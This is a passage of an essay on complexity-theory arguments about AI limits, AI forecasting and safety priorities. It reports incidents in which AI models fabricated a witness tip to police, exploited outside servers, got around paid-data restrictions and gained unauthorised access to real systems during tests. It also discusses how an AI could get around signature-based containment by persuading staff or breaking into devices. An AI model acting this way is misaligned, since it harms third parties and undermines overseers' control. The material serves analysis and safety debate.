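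Chess was one of his examples, and he rated the best programs of the time no higher than a good club player. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, there are roughly $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ ways to play the next ten moves, counting both sides. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, examining all of those sequences would take about 160 days per move.

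Programmers already knew how to avoid much of this in the 1960s. If one reply refutes a move, a program does not need to look at the other replies. If the program considers the best moves first, this cuts the number of final positions to about 105 million, which Deep Blue could examine in half a second. The growth is still exponential, but a chess program only needs to search deeply enough to beat people.

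Lighthill was right about the following decade. General-purpose programs stalled, and the commercial successes of the 1980s were narrow systems that relied on knowledge engineers had collected from human experts. He did not expect programs to acquire such knowledge themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself, then beat the leading program, Stockfish. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, because it had learned which moves were worth considering.

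### A network with three nodes

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest did prove a theorem, presented in 1988 in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. Each node in their network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Two nodes read the input and pass their outputs to the third. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes the network give the right answer on every training example.

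The proof is easiest to follow if the third node switches on exactly when the other two are both on. Blum and Rivest reduced from an NP-complete problem in which we have to divide people into two teams so that no committee has all its members on one team. The network gets one input per person, and the training examples are these:

- With nobody present, the network should be on.
- With one person present, it should be off.
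- With exactly the members of one committee present, it should be on.

Suppose some weights fit all the examples. Each person, when alone, must switch off at least one of the two input nodes, so we put them on that node's team. Now suppose a committee's members are all on the first team. The first node is on when nobody is present, so each member's weight must be negative enough to switch it off. Their combined weight is even more negative, so the node is off for the whole committee, which contradicts the third kind of example. Weights that fit therefore give a valid division into teams. A valid division is also easy to turn into weights that fit, so a fast training method would solve the team problem.

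Blum and Rivest concluded only that it matters to choose a network and an input encoding that suit the problem. Their paper became a standard reference for the broader claim that training neural networks is hard in principle. Engineers nevertheless went on to train networks with billions of weights.

They could do so because the theorem is about fitting the examples with only three nodes. A network with as many nodes as examples can fit them easily by storing them. Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues demonstrated this in 2017, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave 50,000 small photographs random labels, and ordinary image networks learned every label. It is harder to explain why the same networks, trained on the correct labels, also do well on new photographs. The Ingenia Theorem has a similar gap, because its proof depends on a tight limit on program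 length.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain could take about $5 \times 10^{47}$ shapes.

Theorists studied a simplified model in which a protein is a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid. Some beads repel water, and the best fold brings the most pairs of these beads into contact. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-complete, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. Since cells fold many natural proteins within seconds, some researchers inferred from such results that natural proteins must be special. One could instead infer that nobody would ever reliably predict the shapes of large proteins.

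In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Many of the predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. AlphaFold 2 had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, and it also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. For example, if two amino acids far apart in the protein's chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch when the protein folds.

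The theorems are still true, and AlphaFold does not solve the problem they describe. The theorems cover every possible string of beads, while AlphaFold deals with proteins that evolution has kept because they fold dependably. It is much less reliable on proteins with few known relatives and on stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

In Peterman's interview *MIT Complexity Theorist*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams suggests that satisfiability solvers may do so well because real-world problems are highly structured, since a small number of physical laws govern the world they arise in. Williams adds that this idea is not yet precise enough to be a mathematical conjecture. Structure alone can't be enough to make a problem easy, since an encrypted file also comes from a short program and a short key.

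### Is this record a fair sample?

These cases are famous because the pessimists turned out to be wrong, so they are a biased sample. In *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018), Lance Fortnow made a similar complaint about people who argue that P might equal NP because complexity theory has surprised everyone before. He compared them to someone who expects to win the lottery because other people have won it, and pointed out that most theorems went the way theorists expected.

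A fair count would start from predictions people wrote down in advance and include unremarkable successes, such as the prediction that nobody would break a well-designed code. No such count seems to exist. Even for pure mathematics, *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) found little data on experts' odds for problems other than P versus NP.

The cases are more useful for seeing how the predictions went wrong. Blum and Rivest's theorem and the folding theorems remain correct, but it was a mistake to assume that machines would need to solve the general problems in these theorems. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow recalls a cartoon from the standard 1979 textbook on NP-completeness in which an employee tells his boss that he can't find an efficient method, but neither can a long line of famous people. The cartoon implied that he could give up. Fortnow says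 that NP-completeness is today "a starting point to try other approaches".

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if a machine had to solve the general problem, a forecaster would need to know how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. P ≠ NP alone does not rule out a method that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, for example. With 10,000 variables, that method would take $2^{100}$ steps, compared with $2^{3860}$ for the coin-tossing method.

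Theorists usually rule out such methods by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant $c > 0$, every method for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. If true, it excludes running times such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ and $n^{\log n}$, according to lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam. A stronger version, SETH, implies that no running time of the form $b^n$ with a fixed $b < 2$ is enough for satisfiability problems of every clause length.

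The evidence for ETH was that people kept finding faster methods, but all of them still took exponential time. Williams describes a simple one in his conversation with Peterman. It picks a clause with three variables, tries the seven of eight settings that make the clause true, and continues with what remains of the formula. This takes about $7^{n/3}$, or $1.913^n$, steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a 1985 method that takes about $1.618^n$. By 2019 the record for methods that don't use randomness was $1.328^n$, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019).

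In October 2026, AI models at two companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core method on October 16 without human input, generating 14 million tokens. OpenAI announced its own model's refutation ten days later. Both proofs have versions in Lean, and both methods also count a formula's solutions, which is harder than deciding whether any exist. Szeider checked that the statement OpenAI verified in Lean is the intended one, though its bound is slightly weaker than the one in the written proof.

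Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's new running time for formulas with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses:

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The first factor is only polynomial. In the exponent, $n$ is multiplied by $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows and so eventually falls below any positive constant $c$. ETH is therefore false. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false as well.

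The new bound overtakes the older randomised method's only at enormous input sizes. For illustration, we can set the constant hidden by the $O$ in the exponent to 1 and take logarithms to base 2. At a million variables, the factor multiplying $n$ is then about 0.97, so the bound is $2^{970{,}000}$ steps, barely better than trying every setting. The older method has a factor of 0.386. The new factor is still 0.49 when $n$ is $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and it does not drop below 0.386 until $n$ is about $10^{168}$. The new bound therefore makes no practical difference, as Szeider's calculation for the actual algorithm also shows.

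OpenAI asked Williams to lead the effort to understand and present the proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. None of them was paid or had to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report in the Chinese science press. Impagliazzo called the first version that OpenAI sent them completely unreadable. The team published a clearer rewrite and planned a fully human-readable proof, an online review before the end of the year and a meeting in 2027.

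Others produced shorter proofs within days. Cook describes one by Shiva Kintali, which gives a method that takes about $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps, up to a polynomial factor, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. It uses sparsification, which replaces a formula with a collection of formulas that have few clauses per variable. Impagliazzo and Paturi had developed that technique with Francis Zane while working on the ideas behind ETH.

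### What the refutation leaves standing

The new method solves satisfiability problems with a fixed clause length. In his post about the refutation, Fortnow points out that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities, or for the knapsack problem, also called Subset Sum. The best methods still take roughly $2^n$ steps for the first and $2^{n/2}$ for the second. We could translate both problems into 3-SAT, but the translation adds too many variables. A tour of 100 cities might need 10,000 variables, one for each city in each position. Even a 3-SAT method that took only $2^{0.01n}$ steps on $n$ variables would then need $2^{100}$ steps, no fewer than the existing method for tours.

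P versus NP was also still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* about what might follow if AI resolved it. The Ingenia Theorem assumes that NP ⊄ BPP, and a method that takes longer than polynomial time does not contradict that assumption.

The refutation removes the usual support for saying that NP-hard problems take exponential time. Van Rooij and colleagues need something like this step to conclude that scaling up would consume an "astronomical" amount of time. ETH would have supplied only part of it anyway, because each reduction from 3-SAT to AI-by-Learning can lengthen the input. If the reductions turn a formula with $v$ variables into situations of $v^3$ bits, ETH would have implied a running time of at least $2^{cv}$ steps, which is $2^{100c}$ for situations of a million bits. If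 $c$ were 0.3, that would be about a billion steps.

They could replace ETH with a weaker hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{n^{\delta}}$ steps for some $\delta > 0$. Computational Complexity notes that the new method does not come close to refuting this hypothesis. Under it, every NP-hard problem has a lower bound of the same form, with a $\delta$ that depends on the reduction. Applying this to Dr. Ingenia would also require extending the hypothesis to randomised methods. But the bound depends heavily on $\delta$. For an input of a million bits, it is $2^{1000}$ steps if $\delta = 0.5$ and about 16 steps if $\delta = 0.1$.

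### How confident were the experts?

The refutation surprised most theorists, but Williams had already said in the Peterman interview that he did not believe SETH. He had spent years trying to refute it because the failed attempts gave him good ideas for other problems. Impagliazzo used to remind him that its proposers had called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because they wanted people to think about it without taking it for granted.

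Fortnow had been more confident. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), he wrote that SETH and the unique games conjecture might be false but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. He was right for ten years, until AI refuted SETH. AI also proved the unique games conjecture that same month. His 2018 post claimed that complexity theory had seen no major surprises since the early 1990s, but that record is no longer a reason to trust the accepted view.

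Williams had noticed that surprises usually come from new algorithms, while proofs that something is hard tend to confirm what people expected. A large exception had appeared by November 2026. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ steps by the school method, and many theorists were extremely confident that the best exponent was 2, give or take a vanishing amount. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved it to be exactly 9/4. Multiplying 1,000-by-1,000 matrices would then take about 5.6 million steps instead of a million, if we ignore constants. Matrix multiplication was therefore harder than these theorists expected, unlike 3-SAT, which was easier than ETH allowed.

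The assumption behind the Ingenia Theorem is much safer than either of those beliefs, but experts do assign it probabilities. Williams gives P ≠ NP an 80 percent chance, which he raised from about 75 percent after Aaronson objected. Fortnow thinks the chance that P = NP is close to zero, not 20 percent.

Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent when ETH was refuted, as he explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He raised it to 96 percent after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November. The first change lowers the odds on P ≠ NP from about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1. In effect, he treated the refutation of ETH as 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP.

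### Evidence that fits both outcomes equally well

We can apply the same reasoning to a forecast of AI. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that someone builds human-level AI by a certain date, and let $E$ be a new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A forecaster who starts at 60 percent has odds of 1.5 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if human-level AI is coming as if it is not raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

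The Ingenia Theorem states that if NP ⊄ BPP, no fast learner succeeds on every distribution. This is equally true whether or not human behaviour is one of the learnable distributions, so the theorem has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the forecast stays at 60 percent (odds of 1.5 to 1).

Learning that the theorem's assumption, NP ⊄ BPP, is true would change a forecast only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 percent chance that computers could solve every problem in NP quickly, and thinks human-level AI would be 90 percent likely in that case. If the overall forecast is 60 percent, the forecaster must think human-level AI is 58.75 percent likely otherwise. A proof of NP ⊄ BPP would therefore lower the forecast by 1.25 percentage points. Aaronson wrote in late November that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far away. If he is right, headlines about it may seem to vindicate the impossibility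 arguments, but the proof should change a sensible forecast by only about a point.

Some people have a reason to change their minds by more than that. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent to the idea that machine learning can quickly learn any pattern a fast program could produce. If that is so, she thinks human-level AI is 95 percent likely, and otherwise 45 percent. Her overall forecast is

$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.45 = 0.60$$

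The theorem shows that the idea is false if NP ⊄ BPP, so if she accepts that assumption she should drop to 45 percent.

### Allowing for a better proof

The theorem might also be a first attempt at something stronger. A forecaster could reasonably wonder whether someone will repair the proof so that it does apply to human behaviour. Suppose she gives 10 percent to the existence of a sound argument that rules out human-level AI, and 60 percent is her forecast if there is none. Then the forecast becomes

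$$0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 54\%$$

Even a generous allowance for a repaired proof therefore lowers the forecast by only six points. The allowance is generous because it assumes the repaired proof would also cover systems that learn from the results of their own actions instead of imitating people. If the proof covers only imitation, and the forecaster still gives the other systems a 30 percent chance, the forecast falls only to 57 percent.

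She also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Her 60 percent may already reflect a general worry that some unknown obstacle will stop progress. A complexity barrier is one such obstacle, so she should subtract only the part of the 10 percent she had not already allowed for.

The 10 percent probability of a barrier should change with the evidence. Suppose the recent gains on long tasks and unfamiliar games were only 5 percent likely if there is a real barrier and 50 percent likely if there isn't. The odds of a barrier then fall from 1:9 to 1:90, or about 1.1 percent, and the forecast rises from 54 percent to 59.3 percent. Someone who thinks the gains were almost as likely with a barrier, because they are mostly on tasks that a computer can check, should keep the probability closer to 10 percent.

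The refutation of ETH belongs in this calculation too, mainly because of how it was produced, since its content is almost no evidence about what AI will be able to do. A program produced the core method without human help, on a question that specialists had worked on since 1999. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2's output, 14 million tokens would cost $560, though this leaves out any failed attempts, and an internal model may cost more to run. Such a result is much more likely if AI is approaching human-level research than if it is not, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check.

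### Where search costs do enter forecasts

Some forecasts depend on how hard it is to find a program that thinks, which can be taken into account indirectly by looking at how long people have searched without success. A 2021 report by the foundation Open Philanthropy treats years of research, researchers' working time and computing power as "trials" that might have produced AGI but had not. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of success on the next trial after $f$ failures as $1/(f+2)$.

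If we count each year from 1956 to 2019 as a failure, the rule gives about a 21 percent chance of success by the end of 2036. It would also have given a 50 percent chance in the field's first year, which is far too optimistic. The report therefore starts from a lower chance, and its central estimate is about 8 percent by 2036. Other plausible choices give estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

A complexity argument could affect the starting chance in a model like this. If each year counts as one trial, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a 4.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.6 percent. This approach made sense when there was little other evidence, but it uses only the fact that nobody has succeeded yet, so a year in which AI systems proved famous conjectures counts the same as any other year without AGI.

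Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", also for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the search would take. The goal was to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and she based her estimates on several comparisons with biology. The comparison with evolution gave the highest estimate. If developers had no better method than repeating natural selection, they might need to match the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries.

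Most of those animals were tiny and worm-like. If $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any time, and each did the equivalent of $10^4$ operations a second, they would have done on the order of $10^{41}$ operations in a billion years. An exascale supercomputer would need about three million billion years to do that many. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

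Cotra gave this estimate a weight of about 10 percent and gave roughly another 10 percent to the possibility that even $10^{41}$ operations would not be enough. She put most of the weight on much lower estimates based on training neural networks. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

The evolution estimate shows how the amount of computation a search needs affects a forecast date. If the computation in the largest training runs grew fourfold every year from GPT-4's level, it would reach $10^{41}$ operations in about 26 years. If it only doubled each year, it would take 52. A search that needed a thousand times more computation would add five years at the faster rate and ten at the slower one. Growth on that scale would probably run into limits on energy and money first, so a forecaster can't simply extend the trend. But a search that needs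 a very large amount of computation only delays AI by years or decades. To rule AI out, the search would have to need far more computation than growth could ever supply, as it would if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life.

A sound version of van Rooij and colleagues' argument would have its greatest effect on forecasts of AI capability. Cotra's lower compute estimates assume that training is a shortcut, so that developers do not have to repeat evolution's search. A proof that learning from human behaviour is intractable would be a reason to shift weight from those estimates towards her evolution-based estimate of about $10^{41}$ operations, or beyond it. The existing theorem does not provide that reason, and developers have since built systems that do skilled professional work with a minute fraction of that number of operations.

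### What current forecasters rely on

Forecasters in late 2026 mostly don't rely on complexity arguments. Digg reported that on November 25 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65 percent. He defines the term as a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Legg has given roughly even odds for 2028 since about 2011, originally because of the growth of computing power and data. A complexity argument would bear on that reasoning only if it showed that more computing power and data would stop helping.

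Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are far more cautious about the effects of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in people and organisations will determine how soon this affects the world. Their argument does not rely on complexity theory either, so someone could accept the Ingenia Theorem in full, or reject it, without changing the argument.

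They also describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. This gap is almost the opposite of the barrier that complexity theorists predicted. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, yet finding proofs is one of the things AI now does best. It does worse at judging which research question is worth asking, a task that nobody has defined precisely enough to prove hard.

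## Should they change safety priorities?

People have also used these arguments to decide which dangers deserve attention. If machines will never think as people do, the reasoning goes, then warnings about dangerous AI are hype. Written out in full, the inference has five steps:

1. Building human-like AI is intractable.
2. So nobody will build human-level AI.
3. AI can do very serious harm only if it is human-level.
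4. So AI will not do very serious harm.
5. So people who warn of such harm are spreading hype.

Guerzhoy's objection leaves the first step without a proof, and the second step does not follow from the first, because a system can match people at a task without resembling them. Even if both were true, the third would need separate support, which complexity theory does not provide because it has no theorem about how much ability it takes to do harm. The fifth step is about motives, but a company can exaggerate the power of a product that is still dangerous.

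Van Rooij and colleagues do not make this inference. They object to hype but never call AI harmless, and they say companies can replace workers with AI only by relying on ever more hidden, badly paid labour. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, comes closer by calling the case for existential risk a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble has amplified. But the paper cites things like lagging revenues, which don't show what a technology will be able to do.

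### What the sceptics worry about

Van Rooij and colleagues worry mainly that people will mistake a decoy for a mind. For example, if a hospital treats an AI system as a good enough copy of a doctor, there may be nobody watching when it fails in a way no doctor would.

They also worry about AI's effect on people's abilities. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest warns that students who learn through automation will be helpless when something breaks, which she expects to happen often. *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a position paper by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, including van Rooij, compares the AI industry's influence on universities with that of the tobacco and petroleum industries.

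There is some evidence for this. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on maths practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that nobody could use the chatbot for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

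Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found something similar among experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4 percent afterwards when they worked without the AI. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

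Neither result depends on how human-like AI is. The system in the Polish clinics does one narrow job, and a more reliable system might cause people to lose more skill. So deskilling deserves attention whether or not the Ingenia Theorem applies to people.

Other critics think that talk of superhuman machines draws attention away from such problems. The AI Now Institute argues that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both reinforce a vision of AI as supremely capable. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, want the debate to return to who is responsible for AI systems, though they say they also take long-term risks seriously.

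In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts from its immediate harms. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about research budgets, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another.

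Even some critics of the industry think hype is the wrong target. According to *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any of the problems. For example, propagandists who don't care whether a text is true can use AI to produce huge amounts of it, even if the system barely resembles a human mind.

### Which harms require a human-like machine?

Cyberattacks do not require an AI that behaves like a person. A program that can find and exploit a flaw in a server does the same damage either way, and an attacker could run it cheaply on a model that anyone can download.

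An attacker can put up with a failure rate that no employer would accept. If an AI agent breaks into only one organisation in a thousand, an attacker who aims it at 10,000 organisations can expect about ten break-ins. The chance that every attempt fails is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

So even if van Rooij and colleagues are right that AI systems will keep making errors in a vast number of situations, that would not protect anyone from this kind of harm.

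Some recent incidents happened because a system did not behave as a person would. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and had seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

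Almost anyone with the same instructions would know not to invent a witness statement. Philadelphia police said Claude's fake murder tip went to spam and never reached investigators, but they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's report also covered cases where models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions on paid data. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) adds that models filed visa forms during tests and that the White House now requires companies to disclose such incidents.

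A more serious case became public in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, the models acted alone, hid nothing and never stopped working on their assigned exercises. In some cases they tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

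If van Rooij and colleagues are right that AI will always depart from human behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss, that is a reason to monitor it more closely. A person who takes over a job observes many limits that the employer never has to write down. Developers cannot count on an AI system to observe the same limits.

Some harms require AI to resemble humans, but only to a limited degree. A fraudster who uses AI to impersonate a relative has to keep up the act for a few minutes, and GPT-4.5 has already convinced most judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The outcome of the complexity debate matters most for the risk that people lose control to systems that outperform them at most kinds of work. Such a system would need human-level ability, including at long-range planning, but it would not have to think or behave like a person.

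### Do hard problems limit a superhuman system?

A different argument grants that someone will build human-level AI but holds that complexity will keep it from becoming much more powerful than people. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by a pseudonymous essayist, sets out this argument before attacking it. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

- Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or in some other difficult class.
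- Any agent can solve such tasks only when the input is small.
- The best agent can therefore handle inputs only slightly larger than its rivals can.
- Handling slightly larger inputs brings only slightly greater rewards.
- Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all this is true, even the best AI would not change the world much. Gwern thinks every premise is doubtful or false. The first leaves out approximate solutions and typical cases. By 2007, for example, programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible tour. People can also change a problem instead of solving it. If a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way, its owner can paint lines on the floor.

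The third premise leaves out speed and resources, which can differ enormously between agents facing the same kind of problem. Gwern points out that extra neurons also seem to bring diminishing returns among animals. Even so, humans, who have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, have changed the planet far more than cats have.

The last two premises are weakest in competitive settings, where a small advantage can decide the outcome.

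In Go, for example, an AI can beat people just by making smaller mistakes than they do. Nobody expects any machine to play perfectly. A standard board allows about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, and a complexity theorist who debated the essay with Gwern online doubted that even a galaxy-sized quantum computer could work out the winner from a random position.

Imagine that each player makes 120 moves. Compared with perfect play, the weaker player gives away 0.7 points per move on average and the stronger player 0.5. A perfect player would beat the stronger one by about 60 points, so both are far from perfect. If each move's loss varies independently with a standard deviation of one point, the stronger player's average lead is 24 points, with a standard deviation of

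$$\sqrt{240} \approx 15.5$$

The stronger player then wins about 94 percent of games. In a similar example from Gwern, the chess rating formula gave the best program of 2016 an expected score of 94 percent per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which implies a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match.

The theorist agreed that AI could be dangerous without solving hard problems, but thought that Gwern dismissed those problems too easily. They arise naturally, in scheduling flights or finding bugs in software, and an agent cannot always get around them. For example, an AI might be unable to predict how the world would respond to its political manoeuvres. So it would be a mistake to model a superhuman system as able to do anything. *10 quick takes about AGI* wrongly claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, since anyone who encrypts a message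 relies on such a limit.

### How fast could AI improve itself?

Gwern and the theorist also disagreed about whether AI could rapidly design better versions of itself. Gwern was responding to the writer Ramez Naam, who supposed that designing a mind of intelligence $N$ takes work proportional to $N^2$. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent of the AI's own level, so progress would stall.

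Gwern replies that the AI could do better than this just by copying itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation. If work grows as $N^2$, each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much work as the last. If training computation quadruples every year, as considered earlier, intelligence would still double every year. If the work instead doubled with each additional unit of intelligence, the same growth would add only two units a year.

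The theorist took the slower possibility seriously and suggested that an AGI might need a century to make its own design twice as good. No theorem establishes which growth rate is right, and "intelligence" has no agreed unit. But the rate matters for safety because it affects how much time people would have to notice a problem and respond.

### Planning far ahead

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the complexity theorist Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a more specific reason to expect limits. They argue that extra computation is worth less the further ahead one plans, because the world is too unpredictable.

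A simple model of chaos shows how this can happen. If an error in measuring the present doubles every $T$ days, a forecast remains useful for about

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

days, where $\varepsilon$ is the initial error and $\Delta$ is the largest error one can accept. With $T = 2$ and an initial error a thousandth of the acceptable one, the forecast lasts about 20 days. A rival who measures a thousand times more precisely gets only another 20.

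Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a much larger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would win easily. As evidence, they cite test scores of Swedish men, in which heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If running a company depended mainly on processing information, one would expect its leaders to have the highest scores.

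This evidence is fairly weak, since we can infer little from it about abilities far outside the human range. A long-term plan also need not depend on a long-term forecast. A company can revise its strategy every week, and a small advantage in each week's decisions can add up over the years, as it does over the moves of a Go game. But Barak and Edelman make a good case against assuming that a more intelligent system could foresee and outmanoeuvre every human response.

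They also argue that people could use AI systems with only short-term goals to defend themselves against a system with long-term ones. This works only if the short-term systems are reliable, but the models in the July and October incidents were all working on short tasks. Their practical advice is more robust. They want more research on prevention, such as software mathematically proven to be secure, because it would stop human attackers as well as AI.

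### Can hard problems serve as a box?

The investment firm Pebblebed's post *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that people could make AI safer by surrounding it with barriers built, like those in cryptography, from problems that no intelligence can solve efficiently. It adds that even without such barriers, AI will probably be "boxed in" by hard problems that occur naturally.

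The first idea is useful. For example, a laboratory could make its machines reject any command without a valid digital signature, and an AI that could not forge signatures would have to find another way in. Often there is one. The AI might persuade an employee to sign the command, and Gwern pointed out in the online debate that intelligence agencies get around strong codes by breaking into the devices at either end.

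The second idea is much weaker, because a naturally hard problem protects people only if an AI has to solve it to do harm. Stealing a password, for example, doesn't require finding the shortest route through a thousand cities. Pebblebed also says that worries about "strong AI safety" are not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures such as banning research. That standard is reasonable for extreme measures, but it should apply equally to the claim that naturally hard problems will keep people safe.

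### Safety work has hard problems too

If hardness limits what AI can do, it may also limit what people can do to make AI safe. Federico Adolfi, one of van Rooij's co-authors on the Ingenia Theorem, studied this with Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for it.

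One version of the task is to find at most $k$ neurons that by themselves produce the network's output for a given input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that this is NP-hard even for a simple type of network. As with the guards in Dominating Set, a small $k$ does not make the problem tractable. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten neurons out of 1,000, and an exascale computer that tested one choice per step would need three days to try them all. With 10,000 neurons, it would need 87 million years.

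They also found easier questions that are still useful. One is how to find a circuit that works and includes at least one neuron it cannot do without. Suppose the full network gives the right output and an empty one does not. If we remove the neurons in a fixed order, at some point removing a single neuron must change the result from right to wrong. We can find such a point by testing halfway, then halfway through the remaining range, and so on. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests.

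Aran Nayebi examined a different obstacle in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the cost of getting people and AI systems to agree on what the AI should aim for. With $N$ participants, $M$ objectives and a permitted disagreement of $\varepsilon$, there are cases where they must exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. This is a polynomial, so the cost does not explode as it does for NP-hard problems, but it can still be very large. If we ignore constants and set the logarithm to 1, eight billion people would need to exchange $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ bits per objective, or eight billion bits each. At roughly 39 bits a second, a typical rate for speech, each person would have to talk for six and a half years without a break. Nayebi concludes that people will have to settle on a limited set of objectives instead of trying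 to encode all human values.

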